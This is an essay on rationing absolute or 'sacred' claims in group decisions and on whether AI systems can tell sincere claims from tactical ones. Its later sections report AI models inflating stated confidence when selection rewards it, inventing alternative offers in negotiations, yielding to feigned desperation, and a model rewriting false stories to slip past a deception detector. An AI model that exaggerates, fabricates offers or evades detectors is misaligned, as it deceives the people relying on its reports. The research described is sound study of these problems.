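A quota of two absolute claims per person doesn't show whether a claim is true, because someone who holds nothing sacred will still use both on whatever she minds most. "Unacceptable" comes to mean "among my top two", which is useful to know but doesn't establish whether one person cares more than another. To set the quota, the group also has to know in advance how often each person feels strongly. If it gives someone five claims because her faith reveres many places, her neighbours have a reason to adopt a similar faith.

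### Giving everyone the same total influence

Normalisation imposes a similar limit without counting claims. People can state any values they like, and the group then rescales each person's values to have the same overall spread. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, compare several ways to do this. They write mainly about someone who is unsure which moral theory is right and wants to give each theory an equal say, but they expect their arguments to apply to combining different people's preferences too.

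One method is to give everyone the same range, so that the distance between a person's best and worst options is always 1. Another is to give everyone the same variance, which is the average squared distance of a person's values from their own mean. (The square root of the variance is the standard deviation.)

The two methods treat absolute claims very differently. Suppose Ruth regards a share $p$ of the possible routes for a road as desecration and doesn't mind which of the others the builder uses. With equal range, the gap between a forbidden route and a permitted one is always 1. With equal variance, it is

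$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

standard deviations:

| Routes Ruth calls forbidden | Gap with equal range | Gap with equal variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 10.1 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 4 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 2.0 |

For comparison, a neighbour whose values are spread evenly has about 3.5 standard deviations between her best and worst routes. With equal range, Ruth can forbid half the map at no cost. With equal variance, each route she adds to the list weakens her objection to the rest. (Beyond half, the gap widens again, because forbidding 99 routes in 100 amounts to insisting on the one that remains.)

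Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject equal range for this reason. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and has 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer at the door is looking for her family. Under equal range, lying is as bad on the second theory as the ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so Sophie should tell the truth, even if her credence in the absolute rule were 0.000001%.

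A literally infinite value can't be rescaled, because its standard deviation is infinite too. But we can see what happens as a stated loss grows. Suppose there are ten routes, and Ruth objects to route A, which crosses the graves, and to route B, which is noisy. She puts her loss from B at 10 and doesn't mind the other eight:

| Ruth's stated loss from A | Weight of her objection to A | Weight of her objection to B |
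|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.3 | almost 0 |

Past a certain point she gains nothing by naming a bigger number. She has only given up her say about the noise.

Rescaling works only if it covers many options. If the group rescales a single yes-or-no question, each person's two values end up exactly two standard deviations apart, so adding everyone's values gives the same result as a majority vote. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to rescale across all the decisions that might come up, which allows for a person caring more about some decisions than others.

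Normalisation doesn't make people honest, either. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* points out that no efficient normalisation is immune to lying unless one person dictates. If Ruth knows that nobody will build route B, she gains by pretending not to mind it and putting her full weight on opposing A. The weight of her objection to A also depends on which options are listed. Adding 90 routes that she doesn't mind and nobody would ever build raises it from 3.3 to 10.1.

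An equal say may also be unfair. Ruth may lose her family's graves while a neighbour has only mild opinions about traffic, yet the method scales up his opinions until their total matches hers. One argument for this is that without a limit, a person with extremely strong preferences would decide everything.

### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting applies the same idea by setting prices for votes. Each person gets a budget of credits, and casting $v$ votes on an issue costs $v^2$ credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. With 100 credits and ten issues, a person can cast 10 votes on a single issue or spread the credits evenly and cast about 3.2 votes on each, for a total of about 32.

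The rising price is meant to stop people from betting everything on their favourite issue. If each vote cost one credit, Carla would do best to put all 100 on the issue she cared about most, even if she cared only slightly less about the next. With squared prices, each extra vote costs more than the last, so at some point she does better by buying votes elsewhere. If every vote has the same small chance of changing a result, and issue $k$ is worth $u_k$ to her, her best choice is

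$$v_k = 10 \times \frac{u_k}{\sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2 + \dots + u_{10}^2}}$$

Her votes on each issue are then proportional to how much she cares about it. If one issue is worth 9 to her and the other nine are worth 2 each, she casts 8.3 votes on the first and 1.8 on each of the others. If she treated the first issue as sacred, she would gain only 1.7 more votes there and lose all her influence on the other nine.

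A voter with a sacred value can therefore never cast more than ten votes for it, and four neighbours who spread their credits evenly can outvote her. But two people can get around this limit by cooperating. If Ruth and Carla each care about a different issue, each can cast 10 votes for her own. If they both put 50 credits on each of the two issues, each issue gets 14 votes.

*Quadratic voting in the wild* explains that the version Glen Weyl proposed in 2012 let people pay with real money. Equal budgets of credits avoid giving the rich more votes, but they bring back the problem that people with little at stake get as many credits as everyone else.

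Casella and Sanchez (2019), in *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting. An Experiment on Four California Propositions*, tested quadratic voting on four initiatives prepared for California's 2016 ballot. They also tested storable votes, which let people save votes on one issue to use on another. They surveyed two samples of residents and used the answers to simulate 10,000 sets of elections for each sample. Both systems let minorities win sometimes and produced higher expected welfare than majority voting. Quadratic voting did better on average, but it more often led to minority victories that made the group worse off. Because the elections were simulated, these results don't show how people would behave if campaigners were telling them where to spend their credits.

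Surveys provide some evidence that a budget helps identify how strongly people care about an issue. In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned American respondents to an ordinary agree-or-disagree scale, the same scale with added questions about personal importance, or a quadratic budget. Both alternatives were better than the ordinary scale at identifying people who cared enough to act. The budget was the most consistent of the three, but some of the improvement came from simply asking about importance, without scarcity.

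Budgets are also harder to use than scales. A 2025 study gave people quadratic surveys with either 6 or 24 options to test whether a different screen layout would make the surveys easier to use. People who sorted the options before voting spent more time on each one and made smaller changes to their votes. A pilot in Brisbane's Gabba ward compared citizens' answers, given on either a quadratic survey or an ordinary scale, with councillors' votes, but its results are exploratory.

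Politicians have used the method with more at stake. In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives each received 100 tokens to rank about 100 bills that were competing for money. An equal-pay bill came first, with 60 votes. The ranking was advisory, so a legislator with a sacred cause could still have fought for it afterwards, even if it ranked low.

### Vetoes in limited supply

Lawyers choosing a jury in the United States can reject only a limited number of potential jurors without giving a reason. In an ordinary federal felony trial, the defence can usually remove ten this way and the prosecution six. Both sides can also challenge any number of jurors "for cause", but the judge has to agree that the juror is unfit.

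This is a sensible division of labour, but a quota on vetoes doesn't ensure that people use them for good reasons. Prosecutors often used theirs to keep Black people off juries. The US Supreme Court prohibited this in *Batson v. Kentucky* in 1986, and lawyers may now have to explain a suspicious challenge, so judges again have to assess sincerity. In 1988, England abolished challenges that require no reason.

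Dennis Mueller proposed in 1978 that committees could decide by vetoes alone. Each member suggests one option, and the group adds the status quo. The members then each strike one option, in random order. Three members produce four options and strike three, so one remains.

Suppose Ann suggests a road through the valley, Ben a road along its edge and Carla a tunnel. Ann most dislikes having no road, so she strikes the status quo. Ben strikes the tunnel because he thinks it is too expensive, and Carla strikes the road through the valley. The road along the edge wins. Carla has protected the graves without persuading anyone that they are sacred, and she would have gained nothing by saying so. But if she had considered both roads a desecration, she could have struck only one and would have had to accept the other.

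Hervé Moulin extended the idea to groups of any size in the early 1980s. Under his principle of proportional veto power, a group with 30% of the members can block just under 30% of the options. This protects minorities when there are many options. If the only question is whether to build a particular road, there are two options, and blocking either takes more than half of the members. A minority that wants protection should therefore try to get more options onto the list.

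Groups that decide by consensus usually let any member block a proposal, but some try to make blocks rare. Trainers sometimes advise that a person should block only a handful of times in a lifetime. No one enforces that quota, but other members will soon complain to someone who blocks every month. N Street Cohousing, a community in California, has a firmer rule. Anyone who blocks a proposal has to meet with its supporters to work out an alternative, and if they fail, the original proposal can pass by a large majority.

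### An internal currency for food banks

The best-documented use of an artificial budget is at Feeding America, an American charity that distributes about 300 million pounds of donated food a year among 210 regional food banks. Prendergast (2017), in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*, describes how he and others redesigned its allocation system in 2005.

Under the old system, food banks waited in a queue ordered by how much food they had already received relative to the number of poor people in their area. Because a formula measured need, directors couldn't move up by exaggerating it, but they also couldn't show what they needed. Feeding America once offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank, which already had a warehouse full of them. A food bank that refused a load lost its place as if it had accepted.

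The new system gives each food bank a budget of "shares", still in proportion to need. Food banks can spend these shares only on donated food, bidding for truckloads in sealed auctions twice a day. Every night, Feeding America redistributes the spent shares according to need. Food banks can save shares, and smaller food banks can borrow them. Any food bank can also bid less than zero, so that it receives shares for taking food that nobody wants.

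The bids revealed differences that the formula had missed. A pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Food banks with plenty of donated food from other sources saved their shares for scarce goods or left some unspent, while those with little bought cheap food in bulk. Prendergast estimates that the food banks with little donated food received 66% more of the cheaper food than before and 10% more of the expensive food.

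In *Choice by Design*, Altmann used bidding data from 2014 to 2017 to estimate what would have happened under the old queue. He found that switching from the queue to bidding was worth as much as a 32.7% increase in the amount of food. About 36% of the gain came from letting food banks signal how much they wanted each load, and 48% from offering many loads at once instead of one at a time.

Feeding America also set up a committee to hear appeals from food banks with needs the formula had overlooked. No food bank had appealed by the time Prendergast wrote, apparently because directors saw little reason to do so when they could bid more for what they needed.

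Prendergast says the currency worked for two reasons. More than a million pounds of food arrived every day, so a food bank that lost one auction could soon bid for something similar. The same food banks also expected to keep bidding for years. Neither reason applies to a family's graves. If Ruth loses the vote on the valley, winning a later vote on a different valley won't make up for it.

### When the claims are truly sacred

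Suppose Ruth holds both the graves and a nearby spring sacred, and has one veto. If one project threatens the graves and another threatens the spring, she has to choose which to protect. The rule forces her to rank two things she believes nobody may rank, and her neighbours may wrongly conclude that the one she gave up wasn't sacred.

Defenders can reply that scarcity existed before the rule, since a group with limited land and money can't grant every absolute claim. The choice is also less offensive than a sale, because Ruth gives up one sacred thing to save another, the kind of exception people in Baron and Leshner's studies most often allowed. I think this reply is fairly good when the conflict is unavoidable, but weaker when the group could easily have protected both places and refused only because Ruth had run out of vetoes.

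Linking decisions also gives a good result only on average. In the ten-project example, Carla loses 10% of the projects on which she makes an absolute claim, because Ann sometimes claims the same ones and wins the toss. Carla can make up for losing a project worth 9 to her elsewhere. But if she believes that nothing could make up for the loss, a rule under which she loses one time in ten doesn't protect her much, and she may prefer to stay out altogether. Jackson and Sonnenschein let people opt out, but only from all the decisions together. If people could withdraw from single decisions, they could lie in their reports and then leave whenever the lie turned out badly.

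A budget is also hard to spend well when people don't know what is coming. We adapt an example from *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (Braverman, 2021). Carla has nine tokens. This year each token buys 1 unit of benefit, and next year each will buy either 2 units or nothing, with equal probability. If she spends six now, she gets 6 of a possible 9 units if tokens buy nothing next year, and 12 of a possible 18 if they buy 2 units each. Either way she falls a third short of what she could have had with hindsight, and no other plan guarantees that she loses a smaller fraction.

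A rival can make this problem much worse by choosing which proposals come up. If Carla has two vetoes a year and the builder can propose as many roads as he likes, he can use up her vetoes on two roads he doesn't want and then propose the one he does. Quadratic voting has the same weakness. Carla can cast 10 votes against one road, but if the builder proposes four versions that would each ruin the valley, she can cast only 5 against each.

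Institutions can defend against this by limiting proposals too. Mueller's procedure does so automatically, since each member brings one proposal and one veto. A committee could also let a single veto cover every later version of the same project, but someone would then have to decide what counts as the same project. If the builder moves the road by 50 metres, he and Carla will disagree about whether it is a new proposal.

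The most serious objection to rationing is that rights are not supposed to run out. A defendant who stays silent at one trial can stay silent at the next. It would be absurd to tell a pacifist that he must fight because he used up his conscience claim refusing a vaccine. Someone who asserts a right denies that others have the authority to decide the matter, but rationing treats the claim as a request for a share of influence.

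Most defenders would probably accept this and exempt some matters from any vote. The group would then ration claims only on the remaining matters, much as courts limit unexplained challenges to jurors but not challenges for cause. That answers the objection about the pacifist, but it gives everyone a new reason to exaggerate, because a person whose objection is classified as a right no longer has to use up a veto.

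## Whether AI systems can tell sincere from tactical claims

Before a group can ration absolute claims, someone has to decide which objections are rights and which ones use up a person's vetoes. If a proposed road draws 10,000 written objections, officials may want a language model to read them first. (Language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions about a document or write a new one.)

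AI systems are already used in several settings where people might gain by exaggerating. *DOCKET* (2026) tests systems that help with public comments on proposed American regulations. Among the provisions in its data that received any comments, the median number was two, so one person calling a provision unacceptable could supply half the comments an agency receives on it. Earlier research suggests that agencies can filter out comments from organised campaigns, but they would probably miss an exaggeration written in someone's own words.

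*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) argues that summaries of public comments must represent minority views faithfully. Leaving out Ruth's statement that no price would be acceptable misrepresents her, but giving such statements special prominence rewards anyone who copies her. People may also gain by exaggerating to AI systems that negotiate for them, mediate between them, or learn from their ratings.

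An AI system could look for evidence of sincerity in the wording of a claim or in the claimant's record of past actions. It could also ask questions designed so that an honest answer serves the claimant best.

### Judging a claim by its wording

Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether people were lying. It did best when people described their feelings about friends, the topic closest to a claim about values. There it was right 57.7% of the time and called 71.7% of the statements true. But in interviews about cheating, it called more than three-quarters of the people liars. When the share of liars was realistically low, its accuracy fell to 15.9% on interviews that people judge correctly more than 70% of the time.

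In a newer study, *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested four models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 700 statements, about half of them lies. Across 39,200 judgments, the models were right 54.6% of the time, about as often as people are.

Each model worked from one of seven theories about how liars communicate. Accuracy varied only a little across the theories, from 50.9% to 58.8%, but the share of statements that the models called true ranged from 32.2% to 88.1%. A committee's choice among these theories would therefore mostly affect how many claimants it disbelieved. Giving the models passages from the research behind each theory didn't improve their accuracy.

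*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that larger models were not notably more accurate, but the models it tested were modest by 2026 standards, so stronger ones may do better. The paper also suggests that models may judge whether a statement is plausible instead of whether its author means to deceive. If so, they will struggle with claims about sacred values, because "I would refuse any price for the valley" is equally plausible whether the speaker means it or is bluffing.

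Detectors trained specifically on examples of lies and truths do better. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 3,653 such detectors, which were right 74.4% of the time on average. It also cites a 2009 study in which detectors separated honest from dishonest opinions about abortion and the death penalty with 65% to 70% accuracy. But people who fake an opinion on abortion defend a view they don't hold, while a tactical opponent of the road exaggerates the strength of an objection she really has. That exaggeration may leave fewer traces in what she writes.

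### Who gets flagged

Even a much better detector would wrongly flag many sincere people. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 residents call the valley sacred and 200 of them do so tactically. A detector that classifies 80% of each group correctly would flag 160 of the 200 tactical claims and 160 of the 800 sincere ones, so half of the people it flagged would be sincere.

If $t$ is the share of tactical claims and $a$ the detector's accuracy on each kind, the sincere share of those flagged is

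$$\frac{(1-t)(1-a)}{(1-t)(1-a) + ta}$$

The result depends heavily on how common tactical claims are. With an accuracy of 80%:

| Tactical claims | Sincere share of those flagged | Tactical share of those cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 1% |
| 20% | 50% | 6% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |

If 20% of claims are tactical and the committee wants 90% of the claims it flags to be tactical, the detector must be about 97% accurate.

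A committee could still use the 80% detector to decide whom to investigate. It would investigate 320 claims instead of 1,000 and could catch up to 160 of the 200 tactical claimants. For this to work, investigators must not treat a flag as evidence of guilt, and the detector must stay accurate even though claimants have an incentive to make it less so.

### Missing labels and rewritten claims

Developers train a detector on examples whose truth they already know. Pfründer and colleagues trained theirs on stories that people had either lived through or made up. Nobody has a similar collection of sacred claims labeled as sincere or tactical.

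A detector trained on data that labels a claim false whenever the claimant later sold would misjudge some people. It would count Ruth, who sold her family's graves to pay for her son's operation, as a liar, and Carla, who never thought the land sacred but had promised her congregation not to sell, as honest. The detector might help a builder guess who will sell, but it would mislead a committee that wants to protect people's consciences. If the labels came from past decisions by draft boards or employers, the detector would reproduce their mistakes.

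Claimants can also adapt to a detector. Pfründer and colleagues had people and a language model, Llama 3.3, rewrite stories to make the detector misclassify them. The detector was normally right 78% of the time, and the experiment used only stories that it had classified correctly and with high confidence. Each rewriter had up to ten tries and saw the detector's result after every one. Llama got 90.6% of the false stories past the detector, while people got 52.7% past it. Llama reached its largest effect after about 2.4 tries on average, and people after 4.2.

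When Llama tried the opposite task, making true stories look false, it succeeded 4.2% of the time, compared with 52.2% for people. Its rewriting apparently makes almost any story look true, so if every claimant used a similar model, the detector would classify nearly everyone as truthful.

The outcome could be worse if only the tactical claimants used one. Suppose the detector then catches 10% of their claims but still flags 20% of the sincere ones. Of the 1,000 residents, it flags 20 tactical claimants and 160 sincere ones, so eight out of nine people flagged are sincere. Ruth, who wrote her objection herself, would be more likely to be flagged than a tactical claimant with a polished statement.

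A committee could make adaptation harder by keeping its detector secret, since the rewriters in the experiment learned from the detector's output. But the committee would then have trouble explaining to Ruth why it doubted her.

### Searching a record of conduct

Past conduct is harder to fake than a statement. A draft board may have time to read only a few letters about each applicant, but an AI system could search decades of council minutes, petitions and social media posts. It might find that Ruth opposed a quarry near the graves 20 years before anyone proposed the road.

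A longer record also contains more lapses. Suppose a sincere believer has a 2% chance of acting against her belief on any given occasion. If a system examines 100 occasions, the chance that it finds at least one lapse is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$$

A system that treats one contradiction as proof of insincerity would reject most sincere believers. It would do better to compare the claimant's rate of lapses with that of people who professed the same value when they had nothing to gain.

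Even a long record of someone's choices can't show how she would respond to a larger offer than any she has received. Helen might refuse small sums a thousand times and still sell for $50,000.

### Questions that reward honest answers

A system can try to remove the reward for lying instead of detecting lies. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests this approach on AI agents, which are also prone to exaggerate. The agents had to state their confidence in their answers. When the experimenters selected agents on stated confidence alone, the agents raised it by an average of 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a neutral condition. Of the eligible agents, 95.8% raised it past the cutoff for selection.

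The experimenters then added a Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between stated confidence and the actual outcome. If only this score matters, an agent does best by reporting its real confidence. Exaggeration fell to 0.070, but 51.6% of the eligible agents still crossed the cutoff.

It is easy to see why some exaggeration might survive. If an agent's real confidence is $p$ and it reports $r$, the lie adds on average

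$$w(r-p)^2$$

to its penalty, where $w$ is the weight of the score. An agent that is 60% confident and needs to report 80% loses $0.04w$ by exaggerating. If selection is worth 1 to it, the weight must exceed 25 before honesty pays.

This method works only if someone can eventually check the answer, and no event will reveal whether the valley is beyond price to Ruth. The committee could ask her to predict whether she will sell within five years and reward her if she is right. But if she predicted that she wouldn't, the reward would give her a new reason to refuse to sell.

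Quotas and budgets work without anyone knowing whether a claim is sincere, and an AI system could make them easier to use. It could show Ruth only the projects that affect places she cares about, explain what she gives up by using a veto, and ask whether she would rather protect the graves or the spring. It could also ask every claimant to think of exceptions, as Baron and Leshner's interviewers did. That would help people who made an absolute claim in haste, but a tactical claimant would say she couldn't think of any.

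### Exaggeration towards AI negotiators

An AI system that can't detect exaggeration may still reward it. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) had language models bargain with each other. In some games, telling one copy of GPT-4 to fake desperation and beg raised its payoff against an ordinary GPT-4 by 20%. In a game about dividing $100, an insulting player got more than its opponent in 82% of the games that didn't end in a tie, but it earned only about as much on average as a polite one because more of its negotiations collapsed.

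Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, repeated one of these games with six models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek families. A seller had an object that cost 40 to make, and a buyer was willing to pay up to 60. The average prices depended on how the researchers had told the models to behave:

| Behaviour | Price when the buyer behaves this way | Price when the seller does |
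|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 51.0 | 47.5 |
| Desperate | 46.7 | 47.5 |
| Competitive | 46.4 | 56.0 |

Feigned desperation saved buyers about 4 of the 20 in dispute, but it didn't raise the average price for sellers. Open aggression worked just as well for buyers and much better for sellers. So these models gave way to several kinds of pressure, not just to a show of need.

In one of the published negotiations, a seller pleaded that it would default on its loans if it took less than 50, though any price above 40 gave it a profit. In its private reasoning, the buyer first identified the pleading as a likely tactic. But a few messages later, it reasoned that the seller's emotional state suggested 50 really was the seller's limit, and it paid.

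Insistence also worked on an earlier model. In *Negotiating with LLMS* (2023), people bargaining with a model over a car won discounts by inventing defects, even though the model had a minimum price and instructions to negotiate hard. It also tended to agree when people falsely accused it of making mistakes. Models have changed a lot since, so this is poor evidence about how a current one would respond to a landowner who keeps saying her land is sacred. None of these experiments tested claims about sacred values.

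Models can exaggerate too. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some models invented alternative offers to strengthen their position. It also found that active listening and probing questions made up 30% of the strategies people used, but less than 5% of any model's. A negotiator who never asks about other arrangements is unlikely to learn that Helen would accept a screen of trees in front of her guesthouse.

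### AI mediators

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that a divided group might accept. Participants first write down their opinions. One language model then drafts several statements, and a second predicts how each person would rank them. The system counts the predicted rankings as ballots and shows the group the winning statement. Participants can criticise it, and the system then revises it. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports a study of 5,734 people in which participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators.

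These experiments didn't establish what happens when participants misreport their views. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the system "assumes that individuals sincerely input their preferences". They call for research on how people might manipulate it and how to detect insincere opinions, and ask whether people would still take part in good faith if the outcome had real political consequences.

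Because the Habermas Machine uses rankings, it has one defence against exaggeration. Carla can't rank a statement lower than last, however much she claims to hate it. An earlier version instead added up how strongly each person was predicted to agree with each statement, which Tessler and colleagues say may encourage people to overstate their feelings.

But she can still influence the predictions through what she writes. If she says that any road would be a desecration, the second model may predict that she would rank every compromise near the bottom. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) warns that a very extreme opinion might gain extra influence this way. The experiments hint at how this could happen, because the statements revised after participants' criticism tended to give minority views more than their proportional weight. That could protect someone like Ruth, but it could also reward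 a member of the minority who refuses every draft.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) examines a cruder form of manipulation on other models, in which participants submit text designed to make a model amplify one viewpoint or erase another. Screening, structured summaries of opinions and extra training together substantially reduced the damage. But screening for hidden instructions wouldn't catch Carla, because a false statement about her values looks like any other opinion.

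*Habermolt* (2026) lets AI representatives deliberate for people, who no longer have to keep reading and replying. These representatives might exaggerate without being asked to, since AI agents in other experiments inflated their confidence and invented alternatives when it helped them.

### Strategic raters

People can also exaggerate while an AI system is learning. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they show raters two answers, ask which is better, and train a model to give the kind of answer that raters prefer.

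A rater who only picks a winner may seem to have no way to exaggerate. But the usual method infers the strength of a preference from how consistently someone picks the same kind of answer. If one answer is worth $d$ more to a rater than the other, the method assumes that she picks it with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

A difference of 1 means a rater picks the option she prefers 73% of the time, and a difference of 5 means she picks it 99% of the time. A rater with a mild preference can therefore make it look strong by picking the same option every time.

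*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who misreport their preferences to influence the finished model. In one of its examples, with labels added here, Ann cares only about brevity and Ben only about politeness. The model can give balanced answers, worth 0.5 to each of them, or curt ones, worth 0.75 to Ann and nothing to Ben. If both are honest, it gives balanced answers, for a total of 1. If Ann pretends to dislike politeness as much as she likes brevity, balanced answers seem to be worth nothing to her, and their apparent total falls to 0.5. The model then gives curt answers, which raises Ann's share to 0.75 but lowers the true total to 0.75.

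In the worst case, one strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. A method that never rewards misreporting prevents this, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that its total benefit can be as low as $1/k$ of what was possible with $k$ raters, or a tenth with ten. This is because, as in Kikuchi and Koriyama's theorem, few rules are immune to lying. Such a method must either follow one particular rater or choose between two fixed options.

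They get around this by making extra assumptions and using a median. Suppose five raters give a feature weights of −2, 0, 1, 3 and 4. The average is 1.2 and the median is 1. If the last rater claims 100 instead of 4, the average jumps to 20.4 but the median stays at 1. Their method takes the median weight for each feature. Because it has to estimate the weights from limited data, it chooses the model that does best under the most pessimistic plausible estimates.

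Raters can still gain a little by lying, because the estimates contain errors. The limit on that gain shrinks as they compare more answers, roughly halving when the number of comparisons quadruples. The method also gets closer to the best possible model as the number of raters grows, provided each makes enough comparisons. But this requires that developers can adjust each feature of the model's answers independently, which is doubtful for something as complicated as conversation.

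A more serious drawback for sacred values is that the median can ignore a minority's strong feelings. Suppose nine raters mildly enjoy jokes about religion, with a weight of 1 each, and the tenth finds them unbearable, with a weight of −50. The median is 1, so the model tells the jokes, even though the weights add up to −41. Kleine Buening and colleagues' proof relies on the median being close to the average, which fails when a small minority has very strong feelings. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reports that if raters can misstate only which answer they prefer, and not how strongly, ordinary training approaches a voting rule that gives them no reason to lie but, like the median, ignores intensity.

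These theorems show what raters could gain by exaggerating, not that paid raters do it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that raters have an incentive to exaggerate once they understand how developers combine their answers, but many may neither know nor care. Careless answers could be a bigger problem. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings don't express a real preference. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

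Removing inconsistent raters could make strategic ones more influential. Someone who exaggerates by always choosing the same kind of answer looks very consistent, while an honest rater who is torn between two answers may not.

### Wrongful rejection and surveillance

Even-handedness is a weak argument for AI screening when a detector's verdicts depend so much on its instructions. Supporters can argue that a model can put the same questions to everyone, whereas a tired interviewer may doubt the tenth applicant of the day more than the first. But if changing the theory in a detector's instructions can move the share of people it rates as truthful from 32% to 88%, it may only repeat the same mistake with every applicant.

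Mistakes are also harder to escape when institutions share a detector. A nurse whose request for an exemption fails at one hospital can currently try another. If both use the same detector and it classifies her claim as tactical because of how she writes, she will fail at both. Tessler and colleagues warn that models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, so the errors may most affect people who already struggle to explain themselves to officials.

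Searching people's records also invades their privacy. The Israeli army had to pay private investigators to find women who broke the Sabbath, which limited how many it could follow. An AI system could look through every applicant's photographs for much less money, so more applicants with honest claims would lose their privacy. A committee could reduce this harm by letting claimants choose which records to submit, but tactical claimants would leave out any that contradicted their claims.

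The case for AI help seems stronger when the AI doesn't have to judge anyone. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments gave their opinions to the system rather than to each other, and Tessler and colleagues think this may make people more candid. If Carla's allies never see what she wrote, they can't applaud her for calling the valley sacred or punish her for saying what she would accept in exchange. She might still exaggerate to influence the result, but she could also tell the mediator privately that she would accept a road along the valley's edge.
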